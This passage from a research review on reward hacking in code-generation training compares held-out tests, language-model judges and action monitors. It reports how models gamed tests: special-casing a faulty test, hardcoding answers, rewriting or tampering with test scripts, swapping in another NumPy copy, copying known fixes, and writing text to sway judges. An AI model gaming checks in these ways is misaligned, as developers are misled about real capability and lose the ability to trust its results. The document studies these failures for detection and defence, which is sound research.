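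To see whether better tests produce a better policy, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests as the reward and once with HardTests'. They evaluated both versions on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Before training, 38.5% of the model's programs were correct. Training on TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training on HardTests' raised it to 39.4%. When the model had ten attempts at each problem, it solved 56.2% of them before training, 57.1% after training on TACO's tests, and 64.8% after training on HardTests'.

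This result supports spending human effort on the reward, since the problems and training method were the same and only the tests differed. But the evidence is limited, because the 7.6-point difference with ten attempts amounts to about eight problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps. A longer run would give the policy more time to exploit the remaining false passes.

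### Training a test writer against an opponent

Li and colleagues' system, ATGen, uses both human-written tests and trusted solutions. Its test generator receives a problem and a faulty program. It earns a reward if the test's expected output matches the trusted solution's, and another if a correct test makes the faulty program fail. If the generator can already expose the fault, GPT-4o-mini writes more solutions until one passes the generator's current test but fails the human-written tests. The generator then trains on that program. Because the human-written tests confirm that the new program is wrong, the generator does not learn to write tests that fail correct code.

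The 7-billion-parameter version wrote tests with the correct output 74.4% of the time, and 37.0% of its tests were both correct and exposed the fault. UTGen, an earlier test writer of the same size trained on fixed examples, reached 31.8% and 16.2%. The opponent contributed only a small part of this improvement, since reinforcement learning alone reached 71.6% and 34.0%.

Li and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter coder separately with rewards from each of three test writers: ATGen, UTGen and an untrained Qwen model. The coder trained on ATGen's tests had the highest final pass rate on both APPS, another collection of programming problems, and Codeforces. With UTGen's tests, the part of the reward for passing tests stayed low, with no clear rise. Mistaken tests are a likely cause, since about two-thirds of UTGen's expected outputs were wrong in the earlier evaluation.

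The researchers conclude that their generated tests can stand in for human-written ones, but in this experiment they did not train a coder on human-written tests for comparison. They did compare the two on a different task, choosing the best of several finished programs for each APPS problem. Selecting with UTGen's tests gave a correct program 30.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% for ATGen's tests and 38.3% for human-written tests. ATGen closed more than half of the gap between UTGen and the human-written tests.

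Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that trusted tests still have some value after a model gets better at writing its own. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and used tests to choose one. Before training, the chosen program was correct 46.0% of the time when they used the public tests supplied with the problems and 43.0% when they used the model's own tests. After training, it was correct 48.8% of the time with the model's own tests and 54.8% with both sets combined.

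### The human material each method needs

None of these methods does without human work. They differ in what they need and how they use it.

| Method | Trusted material for training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Tests for about 4,500 problems | Reward programs and identify correct ones |
| CoVer | Tests for 4,500 problems, at least one each | Score programs and measure the value of generated tests |
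| RLAnything (coding) | Tests for about 4,500 problems | Identify correct programs and judge generated tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Tests and a working solution for each of 6,318 problems | Reward programs and check generated tests |
| ATGen | Tests and a solution for each problem, from a pool of 3,000 | Check expected outputs and confirm that programs are faulty |
| HardTests | Up to eight solutions for each of about 26,600 problems | Supply expected outputs |

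A solution can be easier to obtain than a good test suite. Contest sites often publish correct submissions, which is why HardTests can cover so many problems. A company training a model on its own software may have neither solutions nor good test suites.

The "ground truth" in the table is not always human-written. He and colleagues note that CodeContests added tests by altering existing inputs, and they found in a comparison that its tests accept many wrong programs. CURE, CoVer and RLAnything all train on the easier CodeContests problems, where the tests are probably more reliable, but some wrong programs may still count as correct. A generated test that exposes such a program would look mistaken, and CURE's rule could penalise the test writer for finding a real bug.

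The experiments also do not establish what share of the tests must be human-written. CoVer requires at least one ground-truth test per problem, but Nunez and Najafirad did not vary the number.

### The need for tests outside the reward

Researchers who put trusted tests into training still needed other tests to show that the training worked. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on CodeContests but evaluated on separate CodeContests problems and four other benchmarks. Nunez and Najafirad did the same. The study by He and colleagues relied on official verdicts, which could not have served as the reward because submitting every program to a contest site would take too long. The reward from TACO's tests could have risen throughout training without revealing the damage found on LiveCodeBench.

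Even a well-trained test writer misses errors that other tests catch. On held-out problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 of CoVer's generated tests also passed the ground-truth tests, so about one in eight was a false pass. In one example, a program had to maintain two lists and sometimes copy one to the other. Instead of copying, it made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. The fault appears only when a test copies a list, changes one of the two and then reads the other. None of the 16 generated tests combined those steps, so the program passed them all, but it failed four of the eight ground-truth tests.

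These researchers mostly held out whole problems, so they could still use all the trusted tests for the problems they trained on. A developer could instead evaluate on a public benchmark and use every in-house test for training, but a benchmark of contest problems may be a poor measure of how well a policy maintains a company's billing software. To measure that, the developer would have to hold out some billing problems along with their human-written tests.

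## The case that held-out tests miss too much

A test checks a program's output, not its code or how the policy wrote it. Some researchers therefore consider a hidden test suite a weak way to detect reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend). They would rely more on language-model judges that read the code and on monitors that check the record of an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the web pages it opened.

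Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety tests, includes an example of what a judge could notice. The task was to write a function that calculates integrals, but one of the supplied tests expected 0.152621 instead of the correct value, about 0.8427. Claude Opus 4 wrote a correct function, then added a rule that rescaled the answer for that one formula so that the mistaken test would pass. The code would still pass hidden tests on other formulas. Anyone reading it would see the rule at once, because a comment above the rule describes it as a special case.

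### Tests and judges on the same programs

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with judges on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. To make cheating easy, the researchers let each agent read and change everything in its working folder, which held the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could, for example, copy expected outputs into its program or rewrite the tests. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

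The researchers ran three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the held-out tests, they used several language-model judges and an automatic check for changes to the test files. Each judge received the problem and the final program, but not the tests, and classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a heuristic, meaning a partial method that happens to suit the tests. One of Claude Code's programs solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all larger ones, guessing that most large test cases had that answer. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs by hand.

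Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules. The table shows Claude Code's results on the other 145, with the published percentages converted to counts.

| Human verdict | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed a held-out test | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

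Seven hacks and heuristics passed the visible tests. The held-out tests caught four of them but also flagged two honest programs. The other 26 hacks and heuristics failed a visible test. They matter for studying how often agents cheat, but they would do little harm in training because they would usually earn no reward.

Across all three agents and 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow for a large input, and the fourth missed an unusual case.

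GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for the 145 sound problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. Whenever GPT-5 classified as legitimate a program that failed only held-out tests, the human reviewers also found it legitimate. The held-out tests added false alarms without finding any hack that GPT-5 had missed, and Gabor and colleagues concluded that the tests brought only a minimal improvement.

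This evidence is limited. Together, Codex and Claude Code hardcoded answers on only four of the sound problems, so GPT-5 had few chances to miss a hack. The researchers reviewed 27 programs chosen because an automatic method had flagged them, so a hack that every method missed would have counted as legitimate. GPT-5 missed two hacks on the nine faulty problems. In both, the agent had written code to match a mistaken test, which looks like an honest error to a judge that cannot see the tests.

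Contest programs are also short and easy to read. Gabor and colleagues compare GPT-5's false-alarm rate of about 1% with the 4.6% that METR, an AI evaluation group, found on more complex tasks.

The comparison also put held-out tests at a disadvantage, because the researchers drew them at random from the same suite as the visible ones. If every median test uses sorted inputs, holding out 30% of them will not expose the second-argument program. Claude Code's three undetected heuristics passed for a similar reason, because LiveCodeBench's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. A separate suite that a person wrote from the specification might have caught them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against holding out a random share of the training tests than against holding out an independent human-written suite.

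### A failed test does not reveal the cause

Suppose a policy writes a median function that always returns its second argument, and the function fails the held-out test median(3,1,2)=2. The policy may have misunderstood the task, which more training could correct. Or training may have taught it that inputs are always sorted, and more training on the same tests will strengthen that habit. The held-out test correctly shows that the program is wrong, but it gives the same result in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to decide what to change.

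Anthropic's card shows how far the hacking rate measured by hidden tests can differ from the rate measured by a classifier that automatically monitors the models' output. Anthropic gave its models coding problems on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to game the tests, then measured hacking separately with each method.

| Model | Hack rate by classifier | Hack rate by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
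| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% |

Sonnet 4 hacked one-eleventh as often as Sonnet 3.7 according to the classifier, but about half as often according to the hidden tests. If both columns count the same attempts, at least 21% of Sonnet 3.7's attempts were flagged by the classifier but did not fail the hidden tests. These could be shortcuts that the tests missed or false alarms by the classifier. On the same assumption, at least 8% of Sonnet 4's attempts failed the hidden tests but were not flagged, and these could be ordinary bugs or shortcuts that the classifier missed.

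The card does not say how many problems there were, or whether the hidden-test rate is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, that choice roughly doubled the rate. Programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one made up 4.2% of all Claude Code's submissions on sound problems, and 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. Anthropic also chose problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had misbehaved, which raises that model's rates compared with the others.

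Even for a single model, whether the classifier or the hidden tests give the higher rate depends on the problems. Gabor and colleagues cite a later Anthropic card that used a revised problem set, on which Sonnet 4 had a classifier rate of 14% and a hidden-test rate of 5%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 defines the hidden-test rate more clearly, as the percentage of problems on which the submitted solution fails the held-out tests. An unintentional bug therefore counts as a hack. Claude Opus 4.1 had a classifier rate of 14% and a hidden-test rate of 7%, while Opus 4.5 scored 0% on both.

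Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, still uses hidden-test rates and again reports 0% on both measures. But the same model hacked 50% of a set of tasks that Anthropic had made impossible to solve honestly, and 23% when the prompt told it not to. A model with a hidden-test rate of zero on one set of problems may therefore still hack on others. The rate may be zero because the model can now solve those problems without a shortcut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists no separate section on reward-hacking evaluations, though its contents include a review of training data and automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company.

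### A copied solution passes every test

If a policy finds a correct solution online and copies it, the program will pass every sound test, including held-out tests written by humans. This is harmful because training then rewards the policy for searching for the answer, which doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved yet.

The danger is greatest when the tasks come from public software projects, because the real fix is usually online. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed records of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at such tasks. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed the tests. The model retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed. It tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.25% of attempts, but only 41.47% of those passed. The team had already removed later commits (saved changes) from the repositories' histories and cut off the internet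 for tasks that did not need it.

The team then trained the model with a monitor that checked the record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found a match. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
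|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged as a hack | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored nearly eight percentage points higher on the tests, so a developer who looked only at those results would have preferred it. Holding out the tests would not have changed that ranking, because the flagged solutions did pass them.

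The monitor's contribution is less certain than these figures suggest. According to the paper's introduction, a quality judge also contributed. This agent checks before training whether a task's instructions are clear and its tests match them. The results table compares runs with and without the monitor but does not isolate the judge's effect. The figures also depend on the monitor's classification of hacks, although the policy had trained against that monitor and could have learned to avoid its patterns. The fall in the total pass rate is some evidence that the policy did give up shortcuts, since lookups hidden from the monitor would still have passed the tests.

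Newer models look up answers too. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor had a model review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks, without showing it which had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the repositories' histories and blocked most internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

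Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 after Cursor closed off the sources of ready-made answers. Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer, so a lookup doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. The second run used the same kind of tests as the first, with no judge involved in the scoring, but its results were a better measure of skill because the sources were closed. However, a developer has to know which sources to close, and Cursor learned this from an audit of the agents' actions.

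Some exploits pass the tests without any copying. In the GSO benchmark, models try to make real codebases run faster while keeping them correct. To identify hacks, its developers had GPT-5 compare each patch with an expert's patch and the relevant tests several times, and took the majority verdict. On average, about 30% of attempts were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The benchmark also requires a patch to reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that also met this requirement, so it excluded most of the hacks that had passed the correctness tests.

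More thorough tests would catch some of the rest. In one GSO task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up the selection of rows from a dataset, which is much faster when the row numbers are consecutive. To test for this, its patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program returns rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7. A test with that list would expose the fault.

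Another exploit would be much harder to catch with held-out tests. OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up a copy of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its patch made Python load a different copy already on the machine, so the benchmark never measured the one o3 was supposed to improve. The other copy worked, so further tests of its output would probably have passed, but someone reading the patch could see the substitution.

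### Judges under training pressure

The main reply in favour of held-out tests is that a policy cannot pass them by writing persuasive text. If median(3,1,2) returns 1, no comment in the code will make the test pass. But a judge reads text that the policy has written, and if the judge's verdict affects the reward, training will favour whatever text earns a better verdict. This could include reassuring comments or even instructions addressed to the judge. Gabor and colleagues recognise this advantage of held-out tests, and add that the tests usually cost less than a judge and may be easier to build into a development process.

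*The Verification Horizon* reports a case of models exploiting their judges. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using judges that scored the code and screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Another judge ran each page, as a test would, using a browser to perform actions such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, and scored the recorded behaviour. Under that judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on test tasks.

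That experiment makes Gabor and colleagues' results harder to apply to training, because their agents had not trained against GPT-5's verdicts, and GPT-5's accuracy could fall if a policy were trained against them. But the judges in the experiment scored the quality of web pages, so it does not show how quickly a policy would learn to hide cheating from a judge that was looking for it.

Like human-written tests, a judge no longer provides independent evidence about the policy once its verdicts are used in the reward. A developer can keep a second judge, preferably one built on a different model, out of training and compare its verdicts with those of the first.

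Monitors that check an agent's actions are less vulnerable to persuasion than judges that read its code, provided the environment keeps the log and the agent cannot alter it. A record that the agent opened a page with the original fix is as factual as a test result. But a list of suspicious patterns covers only known tricks, and the Qwen Team had to keep adding to its list as new tricks appeared during training.

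The table sets out which failures each method can detect, judging from these studies and from the information each method uses.

| Failure | Held-out tests | Judge reading the final code | Monitor of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | Yes, if a test covers it | Not reliably, if asked only about cheating | No |
| Answers hardcoded for visible tests | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, if the agent opens the test file |
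| Heuristic that suits the visible tests | Only if the held-out inputs differ enough | Often | Rarely |
| Correct solution copied from elsewhere | No | Rarely | Yes, if the log records the lookup |
| Altered tests or software environment | Only if the program fails in a clean environment | Only if it also sees the altered files | Usually |
| Comments written to mislead a judge | Unaffected | May be fooled | Unaffected if it uses only the log |

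Because judges are expensive to run, Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter, so that the judge checks only the programs that fail them. That could work for contest problems, where they found almost no blatant hacks that passed every test. On tasks from public repositories, it would miss the looked-up fixes, because those pass the tests. A developer has to examine the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones to find them.

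## When generated-test rewards stop tracking correctness

How much effort a developer should put into held-out tests, judges and monitors depends on how the gold score changes during training. If it keeps rising along with the proxy reward, the developer can mostly let the run continue with little intervention. If it levels off, further training wastes computing time. If it peaks and then falls, further training makes the policy worse even though the proxy reward is still rising.

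Researchers have measured the peak and fall most carefully for learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. There is less evidence for code, and it is less consistent.

### The curve for learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward before the policy gets worse. Human judgements cost too much to collect throughout training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model for a small reward model's score (the proxy) and tracked the large reward model's score (the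 gold score).

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the initial policy by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy has a gold score of 0, these formulas fit the results:

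best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

A higher α makes the gold score climb faster, and a higher β makes it turn down sooner. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning:

slope = α − β log d − β

peak: log d = α/β − 1

gold score at the peak = βd

If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when log d = 1.5, a distance of about 4.5. It returns to zero when log d = α/β = 2.5, a distance of about 12.2. Whatever the values of α and β, the gold score has lost its whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, it would therefore return to its starting value by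 about step 2,700.

With a better proxy, the gold score peaks later and higher. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size and vary only β. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of 10.3 and a gold score of 3.1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one, and that a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

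For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must favour particular kinds of bad answer that the policy can learn to produce. Random error does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gap between the two scores widens but the gold score does not drop.

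Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended these laws to include the amount of data behind the proxy. In their version, the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. While K is the smaller number, the gain grows in proportion to d. Once K exceeds log M, the data set the limit, and moving further from the initial policy brings no more benefit and risks a decline. Data raise that limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

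Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, they tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the initial policy's answers, so they did not observe what happens beyond the limit in a long reinforcement learning run.

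### Why tests may behave differently

A test gives only a pass or a fail, so a problem stops changing the policy once every sampled program passes, as in the median example. Some of those programs may be wrong, but the reward for that problem can no longer make the policy worse. A reward model can nearly always score some answer slightly higher, so training against it can keep changing the policy.

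A test suite can also be perfectly accurate, at least on the programs a policy writes. If a suite accepts every correct median function the policy produces and rejects every wrong one, the proxy reward equals the gold score, and no amount of training on that problem will make them diverge. A learned reward model is rarely, if ever, that accurate.

An inexact reward can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of research on reward hacking, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The review also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection among finished answers, in which the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

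CoVer gives partial credit for the share of tests passed. This loses part of the advantage of pass-or-fail rewards, because a program that passes more tests may not be closer to a correct one. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit did not reliably improve on the standard pass-or-fail reward. Programs that passed only some of the tests often produced conflicting updates to the policy.

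Zhang cites a theoretical model by Rad and colleagues that gives a condition for wrong programs to multiply. It depends on

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted

Wrong programs should die out during training if J is positive and spread if it is negative, so even a poor test suite can be good enough. The agent built on GPT-5.6-sol, described earlier, wrote tests that accepted 50.20% of correct patches and 11.43% of incorrect ones, which gives a J of about 0.39. But an average over many problems can hide some where J is zero or negative. J is negative for a problem if, for example, a mistaken test rejects every correct program but accepts a wrong one.

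How well a generated-test reward tracks correctness also depends on how it combines the tests. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from tests generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, of which only 14.6% were correct. If the reward required passing every test, a correct program would almost never earn it. But when *CoSPlay* counted passes instead, programs that passed more of the initial tests were more likely to be correct. It used the counts to choose and repair programs without training a model, so its results do not show whether the counts would still track correctness if a model were trained to maximise them.

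### Training on tests from a writer that does not improve

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether a model can learn from its own tests. They trained three models for 150 steps on problems from APPS, with no human-written tests in the reward. In one set of runs, the model wrote a fixed set of tests for each problem before training, and in another it wrote tests during training. A program received a reward of 1 only if it passed all the tests. The model was not trained to write tests.

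Afterwards each model wrote one program per problem for LiveCodeBench, MBPP, Codeforces and three difficulty levels of APPS. The table gives the average of the six pass rates. Its last column shows runs in which the model also learned to write tests. That column gives a range because the researchers tried four ways of calculating the reward.

| Model | Before training | Tests made in advance | Tests made during training | Model also trained to write tests |
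|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.8–20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.5–34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 35.1–39.8 |

Training on tests from an unimproved writer lowered the average in all six runs, although one of the falls for Qwen3-4B was only 0.1 points. The largest fall, from 34.7 to 31.1, is weaker evidence than its size suggests because nearly all of it comes from the easiest and hardest APPS problems, and each of those levels has only 60 problems. The trained model solved five fewer easy problems and eight fewer hard ones. Its LiveCodeBench score did not change, and its Codeforces score rose from 8.0% to 10.3%. With tests made during training, the same model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 15.1% to 18.1%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these rewards failed to help than that they damaged the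 model. It also compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether the gold score fell from the beginning or rose first.

In the runs that did better, the model alternated between writing programs and writing tests. Every program ran against every test, and a rule called a selector used the pattern of passes to pick the programs most likely to be correct. One selector takes the programs that pass the most tests. Another groups programs that pass and fail the same tests and takes the group with the strongest support. Selected programs receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. A test receives a reward if a selected program passes it, and a further reward when mutants of that program, which are copies with small deliberate faults, fail it.

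These runs changed both the tests and the rule for using them, because the selector replaced the requirement that a program pass every test. A separate experiment suggests that better tests mattered. In a version of the method that also used a small calibration set of labelled problems, removing the reward for failing mutants cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.2 to 35.3, close to its score before training.

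Fan and colleagues suggest that weak tests stop being useful once the policy can write plausible programs that pass them. Before training, 84.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct, but the average test caught only 6.2% of mutants. In the run that produced the best programs, the share of correct tests fell to 75.2%, while the share of mutants caught by the average test rose to 20.1%.

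False fails could also have contributed. If each test independently has an 84.4% chance of being correct, all five tests in a set are correct only 43% of the time. The rest of the time, the all-or-nothing rule usually rejects correct programs, whereas a selector can work despite a few mistaken tests. The choice of selector clearly mattered, since another selector ended with tests of similar quality (74.1% correct, 18.9% of mutants caught) but its programs averaged only 35.1.

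### How many rewarded programs are wrong

Fan and colleagues also checked whether the rewards became less accurate during training. At each checkpoint they took a random sample of 300 training problems, let the selector choose programs, and ran those programs on the official tests. They then calculated:

selection noise rate = 1 − (selected programs that pass the official tests ÷ all selected programs)

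If the selector picks 100 programs and 30 fail the official tests, the rate is 30%. The official tests served as held-out tests for the training problems.

With a fixed selector, the noise rate fluctuated and sometimes rose as training continued. The researchers call this selector drift. Each selector depends on assumptions, for example that the tests are reliable enough that the program passing the most of them is the best. Those assumptions may hold early in training but not later, after the model's programs and tests have changed.

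The noise rate covers only rewarded programs, so it excludes correct programs that the selector does not select. It can also rise while the policy improves. Every run with a fixed selector ended with a higher average than the model had before training, despite noisy rewards.

Zhang measured nearly the same quantity with fixed tests and found no such drift. Between the first and last quarters of the 400-step runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite went from 14.5% to 15.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on held-out problems improved over the same period. To check whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang trained two of the three models again for 800 steps. That share still did not grow, and accuracy kept rising. The evidence is good for one of these models but weak for the other, because the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about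 four percentage points in the second model.

In 9 of 11 recurring cases, the wrong output that earned rewards during training was at least as common among the untrained model's false passes as it was during training. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, without leading it to new ones. A test suite with that effect inflates the reward from the first step but would not necessarily make the gold score fall later. A larger model that is better able to search for shortcuts might behave differently.

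### Runs in which the gold score fell

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes training models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on programming contest problems. In one of two experiments with flawed tests, the team added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of an earlier model, DeepCoder. Some wrong programs passed all the tests in that set but failed the official ones. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. The team suspects the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force solutions that run too slowly on large inputs.

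In the other experiment, the team added problems whose tests it could not verify or whose official solution failed the tests. Accuracy levelled off early and stayed there. This fits the different effects of false passes and false fails described earlier. But the added problems may have differed from the originals in other ways, and the team did not confirm its explanation for the drop.

The choice of gold score can also affect whether a run appears to improve. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on LiveCodeBench problems without expected outputs. The model wrote ten inputs per problem. A program's reward was the share of inputs, including the examples in the problem statement, on which it gave the most common output among 16 sampled programs. After up to 150 steps, the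 share of a 4-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this second score fell steadily during training.

Low agreement predicted failure much better than high agreement predicted correctness. Programs that matched the most common output on half the inputs or fewer failed the hidden tests more than 91% of the time. Programs that matched it on every input still failed 44.2% of the time for the smaller model and 51.9% for the larger.

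In one problem, a program had to compute 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the total exceeded one billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs, which included N = 2 with M = 20 and with M = 30. Two of the programs failed a hidden test with N = 2 and M = 29 because they printed the total, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf".

Xu, Chen and colleagues then changed how training used the same reward. Their method ignores the top-scoring half of each group of programs and mainly makes the low-scoring ones less likely. It also limits how random the policy can become. The smaller model's score rose to 36.7% with one attempt and 46.3% with 16. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the rule that turns rewards into updates as well as on flaws in the reward.

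Another variant penalised low-scoring programs without the limit on randomness. Its 16-attempt score rose at first, then collapsed as the policy's output became increasingly random. Unstable training caused the collapse, though on a graph it could look like overoptimisation. Better tests might not have prevented it.

The most severe collapse comes from a task where the policy could edit its own test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several numbers and a target to reach by combining them with arithmetic. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, even if the model has rewritten the test. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers recorded both rewards throughout training but trained the model only on the proxy, plus a small reward for correct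 formatting.

When Khalifa and colleagues began reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although cheating would have earned the same reward. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and first trained them on 15,599 example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. Several of these models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of their answers, and the true reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the same examples.

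When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78. Both runs offered the same opportunity to cheat, so the collapse also required the policy to try the shortcut often enough for training to reinforce it. This agrees with Zhang's finding that the rewarded errors were already present before training. Running the tests in files the policy cannot change would remove this shortcut, so the experiment is more informative about how quickly a shortcut can spread than about weak generated tests.

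### More attempts without more training

A system can also optimise against tests by sampling new programs until one passes. The effect of false passes is easier to calculate in this case because the policy doesn't change. Suppose half of all problems are easy, and each attempt at them has an 80% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being a false pass. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being a false pass. With one attempt per problem, the system returns a correct program for 41% of problems and a wrong one for 3%. With unlimited attempts, it returns a correct program for about 65% and a wrong one for about 35%.

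The same system's gold score can rise or fall depending on how it is measured. The share of problems solved rises towards a ceiling and never falls. But if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the average value per problem drops from 0.29 to −0.73.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew 200 model-written programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They accepted the first program that passed the standard tests, then used a much larger suite to check whether it was a false pass. When a false pass was penalized four times as much as a correct program was rewarded, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. False passes became more common with more attempts because the easy problems were solved early, leaving the hard ones.

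Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced more false passes, so in many cases a weaker model could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. The study's standard tests were human-written. Generated tests would probably add false fails, but these matter less here than in training because the system can try again after rejecting a correct program.

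### How the published curves compare

Few published code-training runs plot a generated-test reward against a human-test score, and many show only one of the two. Li and colleagues, for example, plot the reward from their generated tests as evidence that their test writer is better, with no human-test score beside it. With an untrained test writer, the total reward, which averages three parts, two of them for formatting, levelled off at about 0.7. If both formatting parts were at their maximum of 1, the programs were passing only about 10% of the tests.

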